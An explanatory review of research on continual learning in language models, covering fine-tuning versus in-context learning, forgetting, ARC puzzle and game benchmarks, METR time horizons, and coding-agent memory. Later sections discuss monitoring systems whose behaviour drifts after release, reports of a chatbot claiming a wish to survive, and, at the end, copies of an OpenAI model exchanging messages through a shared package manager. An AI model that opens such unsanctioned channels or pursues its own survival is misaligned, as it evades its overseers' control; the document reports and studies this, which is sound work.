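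All the facts were invented, so the model could not have learned them earlier. One set contained 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. In the test, the model was given the description of one of these celebrities and had to choose among four names. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. It chose the names of other celebrities, which had come last in some of its training examples. When the model instead had the documents in its context window, it was almost always right.

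Another set tested logical inference with made-up words. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and in-context learning did much better than fine-tuning.

The advantage of in-context learning was smaller on a more realistic set of 2,200 short articles. These described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right, possibly because other facts in the articles pointed to the same conclusion. Both methods did poorly when the articles gave only one fact about a category. The researchers supplied only about an eighth of the largest sets in context, because longer contexts confused the model, but in-context learning was still ahead overall.

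Lampinen and colleagues then combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. A model read the documents in its context window and wrote rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that followed from several documents together. The researchers added this text to the training set before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model could reverse the celebrity descriptions almost as well as a model that had them in context, and on the nonsense articles it often did better than in-context learning. The method takes more computation during training, but the model no longer needs the documents in its context window.

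Patel suggested that compressing experience helps people to generalise. These results count against the simplest version of that idea for language models, in which training on a record of experience is enough. Models drew fewer conclusions from facts stored in their weights than from the same facts in the context window. Fine-tuning did well in the combined method, but there a model had already drawn the extra conclusions in context, and training then stored them.

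However, the fine-tuning lasted only 200 to 1,000 steps. A model's original training presents the same facts in many different contexts, which may help it generalise in a way that brief fine-tuning does not. The partial success with reversals in the nonsense articles suggests that facts in the weights are more useful when they are part of a larger body of related knowledge.

### A model that writes its own training notes

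Lampinen and colleagues decided what kinds of text to add. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues instead trained a model to write useful additions. Their method, SEAL, works like this when the new material is a passage of text:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", which is a list of statements that follow from it.
2. The software fine-tunes the model on this list, using a LoRA adapter.
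3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software repeats this for five self-edits, picks the one that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more like it.

The researchers ran two rounds of this training with 50 passages each, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They then tested the model on different passages, either updating it on one passage at a time or training it on 200 together. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

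| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's notes, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's notes, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, which fits the results of Lampinen and colleagues. SEAL training made the model's notes about as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. With 200 passages, the model's notes were more useful than GPT-4.1's. Asking for longer notes also helped, and SEAL training added a similar gain on top. But the researchers chose passages that the original model could understand in context, so a system that looked up the right passage would probably have answered far more than 47% of the questions.

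SEAL's results on puzzles are weaker evidence, although they look more impressive. The puzzles came from ARC, an older set than the ARC-AGI-3 environments. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. For its self-edit, the model chose from a menu of options, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how long to train, rather than writing notes. After SEAL training, the model solved the puzzle in 72.5% of attempts when updated on its self-edits, up from 20% before. The same model solved none of the puzzles from examples in its context window alone.

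The experiment used only 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles, and the model, Llama-3.2-1B, was very small. The researchers had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best training settings, so fixed settings chosen by people scored 100%. With five attempts at each test puzzle, the 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. The model could have achieved this by learning one good combination of settings, which is much less than learning how to study a new kind of problem.

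When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. Its performance did not collapse, but SEAL has no mechanism to prevent forgetting. Training was also slow, because testing each self-edit meant fine-tuning a model and evaluating it, which took 30 to 45 seconds. The training also requires questions with known answers for every passage, and most experience at work does not come with such questions.

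### Updating only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by limiting which weights a new fact can change. They used a model with a memory layer of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both trainable weights. For each token, the layer finds the keys that best match its input and combines their values, so any piece of text uses only a small part of the memory. This resembles the fast store in McClelland's theory, where memories overlap little.

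Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also serve general purposes such as grammar. Sparse memory fine-tuning therefore looks for slots that the new fact uses often and other text uses rarely. It gives each slot i a score:

(c_i / Σ_j c_j) × log[(N + 1) / (n_i + 1)]

Here c_i is how often the new text uses the slot, N is the number of batches of general text used for comparison (1,000 in this experiment), and n_i is how many of those batches use the slot. A slot used in all 1,000 scores zero, because log(1,001/1,001) = 0. Training then changes only the values in the 500 slots with the highest scores.

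In the main test, the researchers taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, using many paraphrases of each fact. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with the sparse method. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two.

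These percentages can make it seem that the model knew more at the start than it did. In the trials where training barely changed the ordinary model, it scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions, so an 89% drop took an already low score close to zero. The main comparison also used different training algorithms, because each method worked best with its own. The sparse method still forgot less when all the methods used the same algorithm.

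A fact seems to occupy very little of the memory. Lin and colleagues estimate that a typical fact involves 100 to 500 slots, and updating 25 was enough to teach the model the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*. Their model was trained with a memory layer from the start, unlike existing products. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models and also reports fast learning with little forgetting. In its tests, fine-tuning all the weights taught the model less and badly damaged its ability to solve math word problems.

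Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a searchable file would handle trivia well. They are more interested in skills such as programming, where it is harder to know what to look up and a model would ideally learn better judgement from its mistakes. They had not tested their method on such skills.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The choice of training examples also affects forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. Both methods could reach similar scores on a new task, but supervised fine-tuning substantially lowered scores on unrelated tests, while reinforcement learning hardly changed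 them. The same pattern appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can.

The explanation depends on how far training moves a model's answers from those it gave before. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in a long form 50% of the time and in a short form 10% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. If training only reinforces its correct answers in proportion, the long form rises to 83% and the short form to 17%. If the model instead imitates an expert who always uses the short form, that form rises to 100%. Both versions are now always right, but imitation has changed the model's habits much more. A standard measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

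D(new ‖ old) = Σ new × log(new / old)

In this example, it is 0.51 after reinforcement and 2.30 after imitation.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets on other tasks. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and 71% in the language models. The amount by which the weights changed predicted forgetting much less accurately. The researchers measured the divergence with old and new exchanged, which predicted forgetting slightly better in the small network.

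The important factor was on-policy data, meaning answers the model produces during training, rather than reinforcement learning itself. In the chemistry task, training the model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as the full method. In the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions. The researchers could not explain why a larger change on the new task damages unrelated abilities, and they did not know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

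### Learning from a better-informed copy

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many jobs don't have one. In on-policy self-distillation, the method Patel discusses, a student copy of the model learns instead from a teacher copy that is given more information. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's answer to each question and asked it to respond in its own words.

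In a test of tool use, the expert's answers raised the teacher's success rate from 42% to 100%. The teacher stayed closer to the original model than a model trained by supervised fine-tuning did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. When one model learned chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, it largely kept its earlier skills under self-distillation but lost them at each new stage under supervised fine-tuning.

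The same researchers also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training. Indirect questions required the model to combine facts, for example to name countries that had needed humanitarian aid that year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
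|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles' text | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Correct article always in context | 91 | 100 |

This is close to the comparison that would best distinguish the positions in the wider dispute. Self-distillation almost matched a system that always had the right article, so weights can hold new facts in a usable form, but changing them did not beat supplying the text. The comparison also favored external memory, because a real search would sometimes fetch the wrong article. And it tested facts, whereas Patel's argument for changing the weights rests on skills that are hard to write down.

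Self-distillation worked better with larger models, because the teacher has to learn in context. On the chemistry questions it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but 4 percentage points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. The student also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text…" even though it had been given no text. The researchers suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training.

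*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reported less encouraging results. It compared SDPO, a related form of self-distillation, with GRPO, the type of reinforcement learning used in *RL's Razor*. Each method was used to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. SDPO learned faster at first. Right after training on mathematics, the SDPO model scored 56% on competition mathematics, compared with 45% for the GRPO model and 33% for the original model. By the end of the sequence, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen to 34%, and it scored 10% on tool use, compared with the original model's 49%. The GRPO model ended above the original in every category.

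SDPO did even worse when the teacher's weights followed the student's quickly, and the model collapsed after the third stage, scoring near zero. Wang and colleagues think the two copies reinforced each other's mistakes, since the student imitated the teacher's quirks at every token and the teacher then absorbed them from the student. In mathematics training, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score over five tests from 65.3% to 71.8%.

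Forgetting was worst on tasks that partly resembled the new one. For example, training on mathematics lowered scores on difficult science questions and logic puzzles but improved tool use. Averaging the weights from before and after training recovered much of the loss on the science questions but reduced the gain in mathematics.

These results do not directly contradict those of Shenfeld and Damani's team, because the two teams used different methods and different sequences of tasks. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) explains that SDPO's teacher receives feedback such as error messages, while the earlier method's teacher receives a correct answer. But Wang and colleagues' results show that learning from a model's own answers is not enough to prevent forgetting. Forgetting also depends on what the teacher rewards in those answers. SDPO changed the model more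 than GRPO did, so its greater forgetting fits the pattern in *RL's Razor*.

### Longer streams, vaguer feedback and larger models

None of these experiments resembles months of work. The sequences of skills had three or four stages, and the longest series of single facts had 1,000. Many of the corrections a new employee receives in six months would modify or cancel earlier ones, but the trivia facts never changed. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model could replace an old belief with a new one. Small losses at each update could add up to a serious one over a long series, and loss of plasticity might not appear until much later.

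Feedback was also much clearer than it usually is at work. The models learned from expert answers, texts the researchers treated as true, or automatic scores. Patel's rewritten paragraphs could serve as expert answers, so a model might well learn his style from them through self-distillation. A comment that a video "drags" is harder to use because it does not include a better version. A thumbs up at the end of a week is even vaguer, since it does not identify which of the week's decisions were good. Shenfeld and Damani's team leave learning from user conversations and from flawed or non-expert examples to future work.

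The models were also small, with SEAL, sparse memory fine-tuning and the two studies led by Shenfeld using language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Larger models might do better at self-distillation because they learn better from context, and the results for models with 3 to 14 billion weights suggest this. But a leading model also has many more abilities to lose, including what it learned in safety training before release, and the standard tests in these experiments cover only a few of them.

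## Tests that follow one system through many tasks

A single test score combines what a system could do at the start with what it has learned since. A bookkeeping assistant that handles 73% of its cases correctly may have learned most of that skill on the job, or it may have been just as good when it was released. To find out, researchers have to test the same system repeatedly as it moves from task to task.

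### Three measures and a control

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) describes the classic procedure in continual learning research. A system learns a fixed series of tasks, and researchers run the same tests after each one. Suppose an assistant learns to process invoices, then expense claims, then payroll. This table gives invented percentage scores for the assistant at each stage.

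| | Invoices | Expense claims | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any task | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| After invoices | 80 | 40 | 15 |
| After expense claims | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| After payroll | 60 | 75 | 85 |

Let R_{i,j} be the score on task j after the system has learned the first i tasks. Researchers commonly calculate three figures:

- Average final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (60 + 75 + 85)/3 = 73.3.
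- Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best earlier score to its final score, leaving out the last task. Here it is (20 + 15)/2 = 17.5.
- Forward transfer is the average gain on a task from learning the tasks before it, R_{j−1,j} − R_{0,j}, leaving out the first task. Here it is (10 + 20)/2 = 15.

A frozen system that scored 73.3 on every test from the start would have the same average final accuracy, with no forgetting and no forward transfer.

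These figures are harder to calculate for a language agent that meets each job only once. Its success rate may also rise only because the later jobs are easier. Testers can control for this by running the same model and harness again on the same jobs in the same order, wiping the memory before each job. Suppose an agent with memory solves five of its first ten jobs and seven of its last ten. If the wiped agent also solves seven of the last ten, memory made no difference there, but if it solves eight, memory may have done harm.

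Continual Learning Bench, a 2026 benchmark unrelated to Dou and colleagues' CL-bench, compares the scores of systems with and without memory. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) report in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* that keeping the full context did better on this benchmark than several purpose-built memory systems.

### Puzzles that come back

Lenton and colleagues use the same control in a stream of 200 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest ARC set. The stream has 25 tasks, each with its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and each task appears eight times. A task typically stays active for about three puzzles and then is inactive for about thirty. The grid is new every time, so a system can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer.

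For each puzzle, the agent sees a label for the task and a new grid. It can submit an answer, and the only feedback is whether the answer is right. It can also request an example of the rule. The agent loses one point for each wrong answer and each example, up to eight of each, and loses the full 16 points if it fails to solve the puzzle.

After the stream, the researchers freeze the system and test it on 100 new puzzles from the same 25 tasks and on 100 tasks it has never met. They calculate the share of the cost that memory saved:

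S = (U₀ − U)/U₀

Here U is the average share of the 16 points that the system spent with its memory intact, and U₀ is the same average with its memory wiped. A system that spent 10% with memory and 40% without it would have saved 75%. The table gives the savings for Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

| What carried over | Qwen, returning tasks | Qwen, unseen tasks | GLM, returning tasks | GLM, unseen tasks |
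|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased examples, replayed automatically | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| One tested program per task, stored automatically | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Notes in a general-purpose harness | −1% | −1% | 25% | About 0 |
| The same, with expert instructions | 3% | About 0 | 74% | 7% |
| Weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |

When tasks returned, the agents' own notes saved less than a simple program that replayed old examples did. GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six notes per puzzle and selected them before it had information about which task was coming. The notes shown included the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns.

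OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did not measurably cut its costs in any of three harnesses as supplied. One harness kept a note for later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which the model never did. Another kept general advice that made no difference to the cost. GPT-6 Luna cut the cost of returning tasks by between 62% and 72% in all three harnesses when it was given expert instructions to write a program for each task, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it. The files could hold what the model needed, but the model had not worked out what to save, and the harnesses as supplied did not specify it.

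Unseen tasks are a harder test for notes. All the rules draw on one library of 160 basic operations, so an agent could in principle record and reuse them. No agent gained measurably from doing so, and the small positive figures in the table could be chance. Even when GLM had expert instructions, solved 98% of the stream and wrote all the notes, Qwen did no better on unseen tasks.

Changing Qwen's weights did help. At each point Qwen reached in a puzzle, GLM produced its own reply, and training adjusted a LoRA adapter to imitate that reply. The trained model then solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen tasks each time it took the test. When the adapter learned from two users' streams at once, with 50 tasks between them, the saving on unseen tasks rose from 29% to 40%. Training on four users' streams brought no further gain.

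In this nearly direct comparison of notes and weights, weights worked better for skills that carry over to new problems. But Qwen's training partly taught it to operate the harness. Without training, it solved only 18 of the unseen tasks in that harness, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up. The method also needs a stronger model as a teacher. Lenton and colleagues tried self-distillation and one form of reinforcement learning, but both failed. They did not train the weights of GLM or GPT-6 Luna, so the advantage of training weights might be smaller for models that learn better from context. The first author's employer builds agent systems, but it did not build any of the harnesses tested.

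### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without instructions

Continual-ARC repeats tasks, whereas ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an agent learns a new task. Each game shows the agent a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and offers a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the agent what the actions do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and their designers tried to avoid similarities to existing games.

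Each game is a series of levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine ideas from those before. If a fairly good human player needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore scores 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an agent that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%. An agent that loses track of the rules does badly on the later levels, which carry most of the points. But an agent's notes from one game do not help it with the next, so the test measures memory within a game, not improvement over a series of jobs.

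When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. The designers rejected harnesses built specially for the test because scores achieved with them were weak evidence of general ability. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

### One model in two harnesses

A harness can also lower a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

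OpenAI ran the public games again with a harness that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that such settings were fair if they were general-purpose and available to all users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledged that using different settings for different companies' models could make comparisons less equal, but accepted this if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

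In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on games that it does not publish. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

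| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
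| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The often-quoted 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every setting. ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages, which may explain oddities such as low effort scoring below none in the Standard harness. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 62.7% is the fair figure to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since both come from the Standard harness.

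Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so the gap shows how much a frozen model's performance can depend on what the harness keeps from one turn to the next. Astra's low action counts also came from the Provider Adapter, so they show how efficiently a frozen model can learn a game when it has a good working state.

The results do not show which part of that state mattered, because the Provider Adapter combines retained reasoning with compaction and ARC Prize did not test them separately. The adapter's advantage was also large with reasoning effort set to none. If that setting switches off private reasoning, something other than retained reasoning must explain most of the gap there.

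The results also don't show that written notes are a poor form of memory. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning available, so the Standard harness also puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Other models have done very well with different kinds of state. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the public games in a harness where it kept its knowledge in files. An entry called Tycho, which keeps one growing conversation per game, is listed at 100% on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most results are unverified.

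### Files that outlive their truth

Wu and colleagues examined seven runs with Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B to trace what such an agent carries from one level to the next. The agent could store knowledge only in notes and Python scripts, but it could also search a complete log of the game. None of the runs wiped the memory between levels, so the study shows how the agents used it but not how much it helped.

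Of 2,319 scripts that the agents wrote before moving to a new level, 74% had no further use. When an agent rewrote a script, it tended to keep the general rules and drop the details of the old level. In one game, the new version kept five functions that described how the game worked and replaced four that described the previous level. The agents could throw scripts away because they could work everything out again from the log.

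The system added to its notes but never deleted any. In one game, an agent correctly recorded that its player occupied two cells, then wrongly recorded one cell, then two again. All three claims stayed in the file, and the agent had to check the log to choose between them. An earlier version of the system had condensed 2,416 entries into 106, and its list of confirmed facts included a guess about how many moves it had.

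Memory did the most harm when something true on one level was false on the next. One game reversed its controls between levels, and the agents in all three Opus 5 runs carried the old direction into a level where it was wrong. One agent corrected the direction but kept the corrected value on the following level, where it was wrong again. Remembering that the direction could change helped the other two. They rewrote their scripts so that they had to supply the direction each time, and on the following level they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions.

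Lenton and colleagues cite a study of ARC-style puzzles in which a memory that the model kept rewriting helped at first and then made results worse.

### Testing a system that will change

Companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. If the model keeps learning after release, those results apply to an earlier version of it. In an opinion article in Mint, a lawyer gives the example of a law firm whose model learns from every opinion and correction. The model might become exceptionally good at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit, a skill it lacked when its developer tested it. He also warns that rules based on a model's size could miss small models that become much more capable through learning. He bases this on SEAL's puzzle results, which are weak evidence because the test was so small.

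He proposes that developers build safeguards that survive further learning, and that whoever deploys the model then be strictly liable for any harm. This would give deployers a strong reason to be careful, but a hospital or law firm may be less able than the developer to notice a dangerous change.

Astra's scores show that a model can do far better in one harness than in another. So even when a model's weights are frozen, a safety test that uses a poor harness could miss abilities that appear later, when users improve the harness's memory.

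In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a system's behaviour develops, not only how it behaves at release. Their argument covers systems that learn within a session, through stored files or through changing weights. A system's behavioural profile consists of its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Each copy's profile follows its own trajectory as the copy meets different users and tasks. Ordinary use could gradually weaken a copy's safeguards, and an attacker could weaken them deliberately.

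Testing every copy after every update would be impossible, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a combination of experiments before release and forecasts afterwards:

1. Before release, evaluators put many copies of the system through long series of sessions with simulated users, some of them hostile.
2. At regular intervals they pause its learning and test its capabilities and propensities.
3. They use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a system in a given state will change after further inputs.
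4. After release, the monitor warns when a copy is moving towards dangerous behaviour or becoming hard to predict.

Lenton and colleagues' tests after the stream are a small version of the second step, though they measure only ability and only once.

Forecasting may fail if small differences in experience grow. If a difference between two copies doubled with every session, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten. The simulated sessions may also miss a whole pattern of behaviour. An assistant that stored a false belief about a client, for example, might retrieve it, act on it and store further notes that seemed to confirm it, while copies that never stored it behaved normally. Testers could prove that such a pattern exists by finding one case, but they could not rule it out however many sessions went well.

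Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend designing systems to be easier to predict. A developer could choose update rules under which small differences shrink, limit how much experience a copy accumulates, or pause and reverse its learning when a monitor raises an alarm. They report no experiment with the full method. The closest example they cite is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context, but this example covers only learning within a session.

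### Whether memory can change an agent's goals

Herd argues that a new belief can change how an agent applies a goal even if the goal's wording stays the same. Suppose a developer trains an agent to be helpful and harmless to people, and the agent later concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people. If it stores that conclusion, it will apply the same instruction differently from then on. Herd thinks developers would struggle to block such beliefs without also blocking useful learning. An agent that kept reflecting on its values might also settle on a stable set, which could be good or bad.

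Herd's evidence is anecdotal, as he acknowledges. Some users have reported that ChatGPT began to claim self-awareness and a wish to survive, and others have speculated that its memory feature made this possible. Long conversations between language models have also reportedly led to radical statements of values. Herd had not investigated these reports closely or tried to reproduce them. The reports also do not show that the models' actions changed.

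Pacchiardi and colleagues cite stronger evidence that training can have unexpected effects. In one experiment, models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaved in other areas. This supports the concern about systems whose weights keep changing, although the models were trained deliberately, not on experience that an agent collected in use. The experiment also does not show that notes have the same effect.

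In a more pessimistic reply to Herd's essay, one commenter predicted that such changes would defeat most current AI safety methods. Herd answered that those methods remain useful because a learning agent would still have a language model at its core, and that bad outcomes are not inevitable. In the same thread, the writer Gwern Branwen concluded that ChatGPT's improved memory worked by retrieving and summarising text, without training on each user, and had made little difference so far.

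People can inspect memory stored as text for beliefs that might change an agent's goals, as Wu and colleagues did for beliefs about games. Changed weights and the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves are much harder to inspect. Herd suggests letting agents with memory form beliefs in simple text-based worlds and measuring whether their values shift. A useful control, as in task streams, would be to run the same agent in the same world but wipe its memory between episodes.

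## What deployed systems show

Companies already sell models with frozen weights for work that would take a person hours or days. If lasting learning matters as much as Patel thinks, these products should do well at self-contained jobs and badly at jobs that depend on months of experience. The public evidence is much better for the self-contained jobs.

### Long tasks with frozen weights

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Length here means how long a task would take a skilled person, which METR measures or estimates for each task. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance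 is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

The table gives some of the horizons that METR (2026) published in January.

| Model | 50% time horizon, in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
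| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It gave no exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In January only 31 of its 228 tasks would have taken a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there is little data for estimating its horizon, the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

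The lower figures are also approximate. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on METR's previous set of tasks and 214 minutes on the new one. In March, METR corrected a calculation error that had affected the January figures.

METR's tasks leave out most of what a person learns on the job, because they are self-contained so that people and agents start with the same information. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelance contractors, and warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do what someone who knows the project well does in a day. Patel's complaint is about what happens after the first day, when a new employee starts to do better than the AI. A frozen model could have a very long horizon on these tasks and still never improve at a job.

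The tasks do test memory within a session. METR's example of a typical long task is fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, so the agent has to know what it has already tried. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would count as one-hour tasks, not as a single long one.

GPT-5's results show one disadvantage of keeping nothing between attempts. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. A person who fails at a task may succeed the next day by learning from what went wrong, but another fresh attempt by GPT-5 at the tasks it always failed would probably not have helped.

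AI agents have also ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or platform while keeping its behaviour the same. The job covered 535,496 lines of code. At ten tokens a line, that is about 5.4 million tokens, more than twice the largest context windows that Transformer reported in January 2026, so the agents probably could not have held the whole program in one window.

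Porting a program suits agents that start each session afresh, because the old program's files show what each part of the new one should do. An agent can finish one part, save it and start on another with an empty context window. A new product for a client, by contrast, has no finished version to copy, and many of the reasons behind it may not be written down. The line count and the duration also don't show how much people helped, or whether the agents did the last files any better than the first.

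According to OpenAI's figures from September 2026, over half of its successful agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed human intervention. This doesn't contradict METR's results, because OpenAI's work is not limited to self-contained tasks with automatic scoring. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

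An agent may need help because it has lost track of an earlier decision, lacks a permission, has written faulty code, has misjudged what the user wants, or needs background that nobody gave it. Better memory would prevent only some of these problems, and a count of interventions doesn't distinguish between them. Long time horizons on METR's tasks don't show that memory is unnecessary either, because METR chose tasks that need little prior knowledge. To isolate the effect of memory, a company would have to take the wiped-memory comparison used on the puzzle streams and repeat it on real jobs.

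### Note files and summaries in coding agents

Coding agents have the most developed memory of any widely used AI product. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, describes how Claude Code writes copious notes in plain-text Markdown files. It can read them back into its context at any time to stay on task or resume work later.

Notes can protect details from compaction because they are stored in a file outside the transcript. For example, an agent might write "keep the slower sorting method, because the faster one fails on empty files". The summary may later drop the reason, but the agent can still find it if it checks the file before changing the code.

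Each step can go wrong. GPT-6 Luna never marked a note for later sessions, Claude Code's summary left out the reason for Patel's optimisation, conflicting notes stayed on file in the ARC-AGI-3 runs, and GLM's harness usually failed to show it the right note. Developers can fix many such failures, as expert instructions did in the puzzle experiments. But someone has to notice each failure and change the harness, so people do part of the learning, as Javed said of self-driving cars.

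Thompson, for example, had an agent track his many software projects, with a list of active work, feedback and future ideas, and later a board showing the status of everything. He then built a similar system for an assistant who looks after his house. The assistant added reminders for future dates, a daily briefing and a way to move each project to its next step. Thompson later rebuilt the whole system and wrote the reminders as ordinary code, which sends a message on a given date without relying on a model's judgement.

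He calls the results transformational, and the system clearly improved with use because two people noticed what was missing and changed the software. This is a good result for a frozen model with external memory, but the evidence is one enthusiastic user's account, which doesn't measure how much better the work became.

Agents can also build a shared record that nobody planned. Thompson quotes Patel's account of an incident at OpenAI, which began while a model called Persistent-Sol was in training. Many copies of the model had access to the same package manager, a program that stores and distributes software components. By 12 May 2026, some of them were using it to exchange messages about how to progress on their tasks. They sent so many that the package manager had crashed by 4 July. When OpenAI fixed the security weakness involved, it unintentionally deleted the messages.

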